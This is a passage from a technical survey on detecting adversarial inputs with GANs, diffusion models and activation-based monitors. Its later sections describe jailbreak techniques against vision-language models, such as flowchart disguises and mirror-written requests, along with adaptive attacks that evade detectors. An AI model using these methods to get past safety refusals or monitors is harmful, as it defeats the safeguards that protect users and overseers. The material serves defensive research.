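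A GAN has no encoder and gives no likelihood, so it does not directly provide the scores used with autoencoders and VAEs. A detector can search for the latent code whose generated image best matches the input, train an extra network to compute that code, or use the discriminator's output as the score.

### Searching for the nearest image

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, used the search to look for signs of disease in scans of the retina. Their detector, AnoGAN, starts from a random code, compares the generated image with the scan, and changes the code by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The weights of both networks stay fixed. After 500 steps it has a code $z^*$ and gives the scan the score

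$$A(x)=(1-\lambda)\sum|x-G(z^*)|+\lambda\sum|f(x)-f(G(z^*))| .$$

The first sum adds up the pixel differences. The second compares the activations $f$ that the two images produce in an inner layer of the discriminator. With $\lambda=0.1$, most of the weight is on the pixels. Schlegl and colleagues found that the second sum improved the results only slightly.

AnoGAN was trained on a million small patches from just 270 retinal scans, but someone first had to confirm that those scans showed no fluid. On 8,192 patches from 20 further cases, half of them diseased, it detected fluid with an AUROC of 0.89. An autoencoder trained with a discriminator scored 0.73 because it tended to reproduce diseased patches too. At the best threshold, which can only be found using labelled diseased patches, AnoGAN caught 73% of the diseased patches and flagged 11% of the healthy ones.

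Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, applied the same kind of search to adversarial inputs. Their defence looks for

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

and passes $G(z^*)$ to the classifier in place of $x$. The remaining error also serves as a detection score. Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution, so the search runs from several random starting points and keeps the best result. With 200 steps from each of ten starts, classifying a single digit takes 2,000 gradient steps.

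Samangouei and colleagues trained the generator on 50,000 clean images of digits or clothing, then tested the defended classifier on FGSM images created with a substitute model. On MNIST, accuracy was 98.6% at a perturbation budget of 0.10 and 93.1% at 0.30. On FashionMNIST, it fell from 88.4% to 51.3% over the same range, though people also have trouble recognising the clothes at the larger budget. Detection improved greatly with more restarts, but very small perturbations were hard to detect at low false-alarm rates.

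Accuracy on FGSM images fell when the search ran beyond a certain number of steps, because the generator had begun to reproduce the perturbation along with the digit. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps and restarts may be difficult to choose without knowing the attack. This is a serious drawback for anyone who chose the method because they had no examples of attacks to learn from.

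They also reported strong results against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. For one MNIST classifier, accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack was 98.9% with Defense-GAN and 3.8% with MagNet. They attributed this to the search, because the attacker has to compute gradients through every step. But this only makes adversarial inputs harder to find. PixelDefend relied on a similar obstacle, which an attack later got round, and APE-GAN, which uses a GAN to clean images directly, also failed against attackers who took it into account. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) points out that an attacker can also use a generative model to create a misleading image from scratch, which may contain no separate perturbation for Defense-GAN to remove.

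### Encoding the input directly

An encoder replaces hundreds of search steps with one pass through a network. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this as the purpose of Efficient-GAN, an extension of AnoGAN. Schlegl's group made the same change in f-AnoGAN. *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024) explains that f-AnoGAN first trains a GAN and then a separate encoder, both on healthy images. Its GAN is a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose loss makes training more stable.

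GANomaly, from Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018), in *GANomaly*, trains everything in one stage and compares codes instead of images. An encoder $G_E$ compresses the input, a decoder produces a copy $\hat{x}$, and a second encoder $E$ compresses the copy. The score is the distance between the two codes,

$$A(x)=\|G_E(x)-E(\hat{x})\|_1 .$$

Akcay and colleagues designed GANomaly with X-ray baggage screening in mind. It encodes an image, decodes that code into a copy of the image, and encodes the copy again. The first code may contain some trace of a gun, but the decoder has only learned to draw normal baggage, so the gun is missing from the copy and from the second code. Training on normal images minimises a weighted sum of three distances: between the image and its copy, between the two codes, and between the activations that the image and the copy produce in the discriminator.

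This reasoning does not carry over easily to adversarial inputs, which contain no object, such as a gun, for the decoder to leave out. The two codes will differ only if the first encoder responds to the perturbation and the decoder then removes its effect. An attacker who targets a classifier has no reason to disturb GANomaly's encoder, so whether the encoder responds depends largely on chance.

### What the discriminator measures

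The discriminator is the cheapest detector of the three, because it needs no reconstruction. But for a fixed generator whose images have density $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)} .$$

If the generator is perfect, its images have the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image that could appear in training, which makes it useless as a detector. Otherwise, its output reflects the generator's particular faults. Adversarial images come from neither the generator nor the real data, so training does little to determine the discriminator's output for them. Even on diseased retinas, Schlegl and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.72 from the discriminator's output alone.

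### Checking the predicted class with a GAN

In *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) made the discriminator much more useful by also using the target model's predicted class. They used an auxiliary-classifier GAN, whose generator produces an image $G(z|c)$ from a code $z$ and a class $c$. Its discriminator outputs $D(x)$, as before, and also $p_D(c|x)$, the probability that the image belongs to class $c$. Training both networks to make the class output correct pushes the generator to produce images of the requested class.

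When the target model assigns class $\hat{c}$ to an input, the detector computes three statistics:

$$S_R=D(x),\qquad S_C=p_D(\hat{c}|x),\qquad S_g=\min_z\|x-G(z|\hat{c})\|^2 .$$

Wang and colleagues built three detectors from the statistics $S_R$, $S_C$ and $S_g$. The discriminator version flags inputs with a low value of $\log S_R+\log S_C$. The generator version flags inputs with a high $S_g$. This is class-conditional reconstruction with a search instead of an encoder. The third version fits a multivariate normal distribution to all three statistics and flags inputs whose combination of values is improbable under that distribution.

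The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, with 500 training images per class. The GANs learned from each dataset's labelled training images, without any attack examples. The target model, a ResNet-18, was 99.4%, 92.8% and 61.4% accurate on the three datasets, respectively. The attacker did not try to evade the detector and aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, using FGSM (with a budget of 0.2 on MNIST and 0.05 elsewhere) or Carlini-Wagner with the L2 norm. In the high-confidence version of Carlini-Wagner, the target model gave the wrong class a probability above 90%.

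Wang and colleagues report the area under the detection curve for false-alarm rates up to 20%. The table shows this area divided by 0.2, which is the average detection rate over that range. Guessing would score 10%. ADA is an earlier detector that models the classifier's activations.

| Dataset and attack | f-AnoGAN | ADA | Generator | Discriminator | All three statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
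| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 49% | 86% | 76% | 96% | 96% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 50% | 87% | 76% | 99% | 98% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 44% | 91% | 81% | 93% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 29% | 80% | 9% | 94% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 28% | 80% | 13% | 95% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 28% | 89% | 10% | 91% | 81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 29% | 66% | not tested | 77% | not tested |
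| Tiny-ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 26% | 67% | not tested | 79% | not tested |
| Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM | 33% | 69% | not tested | 75% | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, detection with the generator was no better than guessing, because the generator could not reproduce even clean photographs. Wang and colleagues also measured a mean squared error of about 0.01 per value in Defense-GAN's reconstructions of attacked CIFAR-10 images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is an L2 error of about 5.6 for the whole image, five times the error assumed for the autoencoder in the earlier noise-floor example. A Carlini-Wagner perturbation with a norm of 0.30 would raise this error by less than 0.2%.

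The discriminator probably succeeded because $S_C$ compares the target model's answer with that of a second classifier trained on the same images. For the CIFAR-10 attacks that the detector caught, the discriminator's most probable class was correct 82% to 83% of the time, so the attacks that fooled the target model mostly did not fool the discriminator. The target model classified only 21% of Defense-GAN's reconstructions of such images correctly. An attack that transferred to the discriminator would be much harder to catch. The published results combine $S_R$ and $S_C$, so they do not show how much the GAN adds beyond training another classifier.

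Like AUROC, an average over such a wide range can hide poor performance at low false-alarm rates. Given the 94% reported for high-confidence attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector could catch anywhere from none to 99% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The discriminator took 0.002 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, compared with 12.9 seconds for the generator's search. Training the GAN took about an hour and a half on CIFAR-10 and 15 hours on Tiny-ImageNet.

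Wang and colleagues then let the attacker optimise against the discriminator as well. With no limit on the perturbation, every image they tried could fool the classifier and escape detection, although this took a larger perturbation than fooling the classifier alone. The detector's threshold allowed 14% false alarms, far more than most services could tolerate. (The published formula for this attack has the attacker minimise the discriminator's outputs, which would make the images easier to detect. Since the attack worked, this is presumably a misprint.)

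### Unstable training and mode collapse

The two networks in a GAN train against each other and may never converge. Wang and colleagues note that auxiliary-classifier GANs can suffer from exploding gradients, tend to generate only images that are easy to classify, and become harder to train as the number of classes grows. They used large batches and softened the labels for real and fake images to keep training stable. AnoGAN's failure to train on 780 stop signs suggests that small datasets make GANs even harder to train.

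In mode collapse, the generator produces little variety, perhaps only a few versions of each class. This can happen because the training objective scores the images the generator makes but doesn't directly penalize it for the ones it never makes. An autoencoder, by contrast, incurs a loss for every training image it reproduces badly.

A collapsed generator makes rare clean inputs look anomalous. Suppose 2% of healthy retinal scans show an unusual pattern of blood vessels that the generator never produces, and these scans have larger reconstruction errors than all other healthy scans. A threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate would then flag half of these scans and no other healthy ones.

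The same collapse also makes attacks easier to miss, because an attack on an ordinary scan goes undetected unless it raises the error above that of a typical rare scan. The developer may not notice the problem, because a calibration set of 300 healthy scans would contain only about six rare ones.

### Diffusion models and the score

Diffusion models avoid the contest between two networks. They gradually add random noise to training images and train a single network to predict the noise. At noise level $t$, an image $x$ becomes

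$$x_t=\gamma_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, $\gamma_t$ falls as $t$ rises, and $\sigma_t$ grows. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Every training image contributes to the loss, so the model cannot ignore rare ones as freely as a GAN can.

The noise prediction also gives the gradient of the log-density, called the score:

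$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t)=-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\,|\,x_t]}{\sigma_t} .$$

The diffusion model's score is a vector that points towards more probable images, unlike the single number that a detector compares with its threshold. Its length, the score norm, is large when the network predicts a lot of noise in the image, so it is closely related to the reconstruction error of a denoising autoencoder. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD and found that the score norm rose steadily as the perturbation budget grew from 0 to 8/255.

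However, a norm measured at one noise level is an unreliable detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the norms of clean and adversarial ImageNet images overlap heavily at every level. Against an L2 version of FGSM, the AUROC was 0.48 at level 1 out of 1,000, 0.88 at level 20 and 0.60 at level 100. Someone without examples of attacks would struggle to choose the right level.

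Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged the score over many noise levels. Their expected perturbation score is

$$S(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,T)}\big[\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\big].$$

To see how an attack affects it, suppose clean images follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_x^2$ for each pixel value. A perturbation $\delta$ then shifts $S$ by a vector of approximate size

$$\left\|\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\delta}{\gamma_t^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_t^2}\right]\right\| .$$

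With the usual scaling of images, the denominator grows with the noise level, so too much noise hides the perturbation. The best results came from $T=20$ on CIFAR-10 and $T=50$ on ImageNet. The average was much less sensitive to $T$ than the single-level norm, but it still failed at very small values.

The simplest detector uses the length of $S(x)$ and needs no attacks for training. The full method, EPS-AD, also makes use of its direction. It compares $S(x)$ with the same vector for a set of clean images, using a similarity function $k$, and flags inputs for which the average similarity

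$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k\big(S(x_i),S(x)\big)$$

is low. But $k$ contains a neural network, which Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 clean images and 20,000 FGSM images with a budget of 1/255. EPS-AD is thus partly a supervised detector, even though its generative model learned only from clean images.

The table gives AUROCs against attackers who ignore the detector. All budgets use the L-infinity norm.

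| Dataset | Attack and budget | Norm at one noise level | Norm of the averaged score | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 2/255 | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative FGSM, 2/255 | 0.927 | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | PGD, 4/255 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet | Iterative FGSM, 4/255 | 0.721 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet | PGD, 1/255 | 0.535 | 0.615 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet | Iterative FGSM, 1/255 | 0.524 | 0.562 | 0.985 |

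The CIFAR-10 results are a big improvement on earlier generative detectors. The conditional VAE of Kalaria and colleagues scored 0.78 against PGD with a budget of 8/255. The averaged norm reaches 0.995 with a budget of 2/255 and needs no class labels. The classifiers and attack settings differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

On ImageNet with an attack budget of 1/255, the norms perform close to chance and only EPS-AD works well, though its similarity function was trained on attacks with that same budget. The diffusion model still contributes, because the same similarity function applied to raw pixels scored only about 0.71 at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

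Each AUROC comes from 500 clean and 500 adversarial images, too few to measure very low false-alarm rates, and the iterative attacks ran for only five steps.

*Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) gets similar results with a more openly supervised method. It takes the perturbations from one known attack, FGSM, varies them to imitate unknown attacks, and trains a detector to tell the resulting images from natural ones. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the detector scored 0.993 and 0.994 against two attacks it hadn't been trained on. EPS-AD also performed well in that comparison.

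### Borrowing a pretrained generator

Zhang and colleagues downloaded two pretrained diffusion models, one trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and the other on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million. Using pretrained models is a major practical advantage over the GAN-based detectors, all of which required training a generator for the task.

The borrowed diffusion model need not have been trained on the dataset being examined. When Zhang and colleagues used the ImageNet model to examine CIFAR-10 photographs, AUROCs across twelve attacks ranged from 0.966 to 0.999, almost the same range as with the CIFAR-10 model. But both datasets contain everyday photographs, so this is little evidence of how well the method would work on X-rays or retinal scans. EPS-AD's similarity function also still needs its own clean and attacked images.

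The method is also much faster than a GAN search because it does not have to find a matching image. It takes 0.043 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 2.4 seconds for a larger ImageNet image.

### Purification by adding and removing noise

A diffusion model can also do the job of MagNet's reformer. Purification adds noise up to a chosen level $t^*$, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and gives the cleaned image to the classifier. The added noise should be large enough to hide the perturbation, so that the model removes both.

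Purification therefore needs much more noise than detection. A common choice for purifying CIFAR-10 images is $t^*=100$ out of 1,000. With the usual noise schedule, this adds noise with a standard deviation of more than 40/255 per pixel value, while a typical perturbation changes each value by at most 8/255. At level 20, the highest that Zhang and colleagues used for detection on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is about 10/255, and much of the perturbation's effect remains measurable.

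But heavy noise also destroys real detail, which the model then has to fill in. Sun and colleagues show a picture of a dog that the classifier labelled correctly after purification with $t^*=60$ but labelled as a frog with $t^*=100$. For another image, $t^*=100$ added too little noise to remove the attack. They therefore use the score norm to set $t^*$ for each image, adding less noise to images that look clean. They report that adding this step to existing purification methods improves accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

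### Attacks on diffusion-based detectors

Attackers can optimise against diffusion models too. Zhang and colleagues tested a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 that maximises

$$L(\theta,\hat{x},y)-\alpha\,M(\hat{x}),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the attacked image, $M$ is EPS-AD's measure of how far it lies from clean images, and $\alpha$ sets how much effort goes into evading the detector. EPS-AD's AUROC fell from 1.000 with $\alpha=0$ to 0.935 with $\alpha=0.00001$ and 0.915 with $\alpha=1$.

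They conclude that EPS-AD is robust, because the share of images that fooled the classifier also fell, from 96% at $\alpha=0$ to 4% at $\alpha=1$. But a sensible attacker would not choose $\alpha=1$, where 96% of attacks fail. They do not report the useful figure, which would be the largest share of images, at any $\alpha$, that both fool the classifier and escape detection. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes EPS-AD as vulnerable to later adaptive attacks that also use diffusion models.

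Zhou and colleagues tested inputs in batches, using the classifier's activations instead of a generative model. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch, their test flagged every batch of ten PGD images on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. An attack designed to evade the test reduced this to 82%, but the test still flagged 99.8% of batches when they contained 20 images. These batches contained only adversarial images. When 40 of the 50 images in a batch were clean, the test flagged only 35% of batches, even though the attacker did not know about the test.

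## Watching a model's activations instead of its inputs

The batch test of Zhou and colleagues examines only a classifier's activations, not the image itself. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reviews other detection methods and finds that most depend on a score calculated or learned from the classifier's internal response. Activations may have two advantages over pixels for an anomaly detector: they contain less irrelevant detail, and a small change to the input can grow as it passes through the layers.

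### Why an attack may be easier to see inside the model

A trained classifier has already discarded some of the detail that does not help to tell the classes apart, so its activations may avoid part of the noise floor that hides small perturbations from a pixel autoencoder. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp et al., 2026) makes a related argument about ordinary anomalies: training limits the values that each neuron produces on normal inputs, so a value outside the usual range is a warning sign. Checking the range takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes the value.

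The argument about growth comes from Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*. Let $z_L(x)$ be the activations after $L$ layers, and suppose that layer $l$ stretches the distance between two inputs by at most a factor $K_l$. Then

$$\|z_L(x+\delta)-z_L(x)\|\;\le\;K_L\cdots K_2K_1\,\|\delta\| .$$

Wójcik and colleagues argue that, in practice, each layer can enlarge a perturbation by a factor above 1, so a tiny change in the input can become a large one in the last layers. Ten layers with a factor of 1.5 each, for example, could enlarge it almost 58 times.

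The inequality gives only an upper limit on growth, and random noise may grow much less. But an attacker chooses $\delta$ to change the output, so $\delta$ probably lies in directions that the network amplifies. This helps the detector only if $\delta$ grows faster than the variation between clean inputs, because the same layers push clean images of different classes apart.

*Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) shows that activations after an early block of a ResNet-18 classifier are visibly noisier for a handwritten 3 attacked with PGD than for the clean digit. This is a single example, with a large perturbation budget of 0.2.

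A successful attack must change the activations somewhere, because the input affects the output only through them. But activations close to the output may look entirely normal for the wrong class. The designer of a detector therefore has to choose which layers to monitor carefully or monitor several of them.

### Layer-wise autoencoders

Early detectors of this kind learned from examples of attacks. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to a classifier and trained that network to separate genuine inputs from attacked ones. Wójcik and colleagues wanted a detector that could also work without attack data.

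One method leaves a trained classifier unchanged and trains an autoencoder at the end of each main block of layers to reproduce the activations of clean images. For a new image, each autoencoder gives a reconstruction error and the length of its latent code. An isolation forest, trained only on clean training images, combines these numbers from all the autoencoders. An isolation forest is a standard anomaly detector that splits the data repeatedly at random and treats a point as anomalous if few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

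Wójcik and colleagues also built a supervised version, replacing the isolation forest with a classifier trained on a tenth of the test set, including examples of the attack it would face. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for two target models, DenseNet and ResNet-34. The images counted as clean included some with harmless random noise, and the attacker did not know about the detector.

| Attack | DenseNet: clean data only | DenseNet: trained on the attack | ResNet: clean data only | ResNet: trained on the attack |
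|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| DeepFool | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The supervised version detects Carlini-Wagner attacks well, so the autoencoders evidently capture useful information about them. The isolation forest is trained without attack examples, so it cannot learn which kinds of deviation indicate an attack. The supervised version in the table used the full latent codes, but Wójcik and colleagues found that giving it only the two numbers per layer lowered the average AUROC by 0.01, so most of its advantage over the isolation forest comes from the labelled attacks.

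The clean-only results are no better than those of some detectors that reconstruct pixels and also use the target model's prediction. On Carlini-Wagner attacks against CIFAR-10 classifiers, Kalaria and colleagues' conditional VAE and Vacanti and Van Looveren's divergence-trained autoencoder both scored above 0.85. The target models and attack settings differed, but using activations does not by itself solve the problem of small perturbations.

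When Wójcik and colleagues increased the perturbation, the reconstruction error of the activations rose more than the latent code moved, which suggests that adversarial inputs move off the manifold of normal data more than along it. FGSM images already produced abnormal activations in early layers. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD images stayed close to normal for several layers and were easiest to separate from normal images in the last layers, so an attacked image can look normal as an input and still produce abnormal activations in the classifier.

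Newer work on activations also detects some attacks better than others. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) looks for inputs that a model processes in an unusual way. With a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on PGD and 0.97 on AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. It scored 0.88 on FGSM and 0.89 on Square, an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs. The test did not include Carlini-Wagner.

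### When the attacker alters the activations

A camera or sensor may be too weak to run a whole neural network. In collaborative inference, the device runs the early layers and sends their activations to a nearby server, which runs the rest. Someone who intercepts the transmission can alter the activations without changing the image, so a detector that examines only the image would miss the attack.

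Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, studied such an attack. The attacker collects transmitted activations and trains a VAE on them. To alter a message with latent code $z_o$, the attacker blends it with another code $z_t$,

$$z_\nu=(1-\nu)z_o+\nu z_t ,$$

and sends the server the activations decoded from $z_\nu$. A larger $\nu$ makes the attack stronger. The attacker does not know the target model's architecture and has no access to the detector.

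The detector is also a VAE, trained on activations collected during a period without attacks. During training, an extra component shifts the latent codes to imitate anomalies, and the decoder learns to turn the shifted codes into outputs that differ from normal data. The detector scores each message by its reconstruction error and by how far its latent code is from what is expected for normal data.

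On a clean channel, a simple rule that flags messages too far from the normal range of the two scores caught 94.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of legitimate messages. On a noisy channel, it caught 95.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 30.1% of legitimate messages.

The target model can tolerate noise that ruins the detector. Noise that Yousefi and Debroy call severe lowered the accuracy of VGG19, an image classifier, by less than one percentage point. The noise comes in bursts, which add large spikes to a few values and leave the others almost unchanged. Suppose a message has 1,000 values, each with an error of 0.1, so the squared errors add up to 10. If ten of the errors grow to 10, the total rises to about 1,010, but the median error is still 0.1.

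Yousefi and Debroy therefore added the median error and a measure of how widely the errors spread around it:

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\mathrm{median}_i\,\big|R_i-\mathrm{median}(R)\big| ,$$

where $R_i$ is the absolute error in value $i$. Spikes in a few values barely affect either statistic. An attack that replaces the whole message should affect both, because it changes most of the values a little. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, then combines the four scores. The table shows the range of AUROCs for VGG19, with the device running the first 20 layers and $\nu$ varying from 0.2 to 1.

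| Noise | Loss of classifier accuracy (percentage points) | AUROC without the noise statistics | AUROC with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.16 | 0.35–0.73 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Severe | 0.57 | 0.31–0.65 | 0.56–0.85 |
| Extreme | 8.29 | 0.43–0.64 | 0.47–0.69 |

Yousefi and Debroy's summary reports AUROCs of up to 90%, but results in individual settings range from 0.47 to 1.00. Much depends on where the network is split between the device and the server. Under severe noise and with $\nu=0.8$, the detector scored at least 0.99 when VGG19 was split after layer 12, 16 or 18, but only 0.56 after layer 20. AlexNet was also hardest to protect at its deepest split, while MobileNet was harder to protect at an early one.

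For VGG19 and AlexNet, this is the reverse of what Wójcik and colleagues found for most attacks. The difference makes sense because an attack on pixels can grow as it passes through the layers, while an attacker who writes directly into layer 20 skips the earlier ones. Yousefi and Debroy add that deeper activations carry more of an image's meaning, which helps the attacker's VAE produce convincing forgeries.

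### Using a model's own sense of harm

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. A jailbreak is an input designed to make such a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks add small perturbations to an image, as attacks on classifiers do. Others disguise the request, for example as a flowchart, and a person may easily notice the change.

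Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, developed a detector that needs no jailbreaks for training. It starts from the activations $e^l$ that layer $l$ produces at the last token of the input, where a token is a word, part of a word or a piece of an image. For each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the request is harmful:

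$$C_l(e^l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_l^{T}e^l+b_l)}} .$$

The weights $w_l$ and the constant $b_l$ come from training on 100 pairs of safe and harmful requests. The classifiers are tested on another 100 pairs, and the detector keeps only the layers where accuracy reaches 90%. The harmful requests are undisguised and come with matching pictures.

An autoencoder then learns the normal pattern of these probabilities across layers from 320 safe inputs, with 80 more for validation. Its reconstruction error is the detector's score. On average, jailbreaks produce probabilities between those of safe and openly harmful requests. But the ranges for safe inputs and jailbreaks overlap by more than 40% in a typical layer, so no single layer is enough to reliably separate the two.

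The autoencoder can learn from only 320 examples because the linear classifiers shrink its input. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer produces 131,072 numbers for the last token alone, which the classifiers reduce to at most 32. When Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder the raw activations instead, performance fell more than in any of their other comparisons.

The detector was tested on three open-weight models and six jailbreak methods. VAJM and UMK optimise perturbations of the image, and UMK also optimises text. FC-Attack uses flowcharts, JOOD transforms the input into an unfamiliar form, HADES builds and perturbs an image, and MML scrambles the request and has the model reconstruct it. The table gives the AUROC, followed by the detection rate at 1% false alarms.

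| Jailbreak | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | 0.990; 47.7% | 1.000; 99.9% | 0.990; 70.5% |
| JOOD | 0.967; 44.3% | 0.989; 81.5% | 0.968; 76.7% |
| HADES | 0.999; 98.0% | 0.999; 98.3% | 0.998; 99.8% |
| MML | 0.965; 0% | 0.925; 0% | 0.880; 0% |
| VAJM | 0.996; 79.7% | 1.000; 99.5% | 0.994; 93.8% |
| UMK | 0.976; 22.3% | 0.989; 79.0% | 0.992; 89.5% |
| Average | 0.982; 48.7% | 0.984; 76.4% | 0.971; 71.7% |

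On LLaVA, the detector catches no MML attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, but the published scores imply that it catches more than 90% of them when the threshold is set to flag 10% of about 100 held-out safe inputs. An MML prompt shows the harmful request in mirror writing and supplies a jumbled list of its words, so the model does not represent it as especially harmful. Liang and colleagues found that a harmless request to write code for a figure scored higher than one of these attacks.

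The three detectors that used only the models' inputs and outputs did far worse, with average AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.60. One of them, MirrorCheck, generates a new image from the model's caption and compares it with the original. This suits attacks that make the model misdescribe a picture, but the comparison reveals little when the model describes the picture correctly and the problem is the request.

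The safe and attacked inputs in the main test came mostly from two different collections, so the detector may have picked up differences between the collections that are unrelated to attacks. Liang and colleagues partly addressed this by scoring harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics from a third collection. Their average scores were close to those of the other safe inputs and well below the average for any of the jailbreaks.

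Replacing the harmful requests with ones from another public collection changed the average AUROC by less than 0.02 on every model. Training the autoencoder on harmful requests as well had mixed results. On CogVLM, the AUROC for MML rose from 0.88 to 0.99, but on Qwen2.5-VL the AUROC for JOOD fell from 0.99 to 0.90. The extra labels seem to have fitted the detector more closely to particular kinds of attack, which is the usual weakness of supervised detectors.

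This method relies on the target model having already learned to recognise harmful requests. There is no obvious equivalent for a picture of a panda altered so that a classifier labels it a gibbon, because neither label is harmful.

### Sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) deals with image perturbations that make a vision-language model describe a picture wrongly. Its detector, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder whose latent code has 32,768 numbers, only 64 of which can be active for each token. Each number, or feature, tends to respond to a particular pattern in the model's activations.

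The researchers trained the autoencoder to reproduce Qwen2.5-VL-3B's activations on 500,000 samples from a public dataset. They then tried its reconstruction error as an anomaly score, but it differed negligibly between clean and attacked images. One likely reason is that a code with so many features can represent attacked activations about as well as clean ones, just as an autoencoder trained on 4s and 7s can reconstruct a 9.

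They turned to the features themselves. For feature $i$ and image $x$, let $a_{i,t}(x)$ be the feature's value at image token $t$, and let $n_i(x)$ be the number of image tokens where it is active. The researchers computed

$$s_i(x)=\max_t a_{i,t}(x)\cdot\log\big(1+n_i(x)\big),$$

which is high for features that respond strongly, over a large part of the image, or both. They averaged this over 800 clean images and over 100 attacked ones, and selected the 256 features for which the attacked average exceeded the clean one by the most. To score a new image, SAEgis counts how many of these features are active per image token on average.

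The detector uses a further 100 clean images to set its threshold for a target false-alarm rate of 2%, but the threshold is uncertain with so few images. The most reliable version averages the counts from three layers, each with its own autoencoder. It caught 97% of attacks on average when the features and test images came from the same dataset. The attacks were SSA-CWA and two stronger recent methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, and the attackers did not know about the detector.

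SAEgis worked fairly well on new kinds of image. With features chosen on ordinary photographs from one dataset and tested on medical images, it caught 90% to 93% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean images. With features chosen on medical images and tested on those photographs, it caught every FOA-Attack image, but the reported precision implies that it also flagged 22 of 100 clean photographs, against a target of two. A simpler detector that compared the raw activations with the averages for clean and attacked images flagged about 78.

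Some layers did poorly when the attack changed. The researchers chose features using SSA-CWA attacks, then tested them on the same photographs altered with M-Attack. The layer that passes visual information to the language model caught only 35% of the M-Attack images, while the first layer of the vision network caught 91% and the three layers together caught 99%. The researchers suggest that different attacks leave similar traces in fine texture but change the overall meaning of an image in different ways.

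SAEgis is a supervised detector because it needs attacked images to choose its features, but it needs only a few. In one test on unfamiliar images, ten attacked examples and 800 clean ones were enough for an F1 score of about 80%. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are real.

### Following a prompt through the layers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, track how an input's position changes from layer to layer. Their method, MTK, is mainly for text jailbreaks. It is based on the idea that a jailbreak is a harmful request that the model comes to treat as acceptable, so its activations should resemble those of harmful prompts in some layers and harmless prompts in others.

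MTK keeps a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by the distance between their last-token activations and those of the new prompt. It then finds the ten nearest harmless prompts and averages their positions in the list. The average is 5.5 if these are the ten nearest prompts of any kind, and 15.5 if ten harmful prompts are closer than all of them. The averages from all the layers form the prompt's trajectory.

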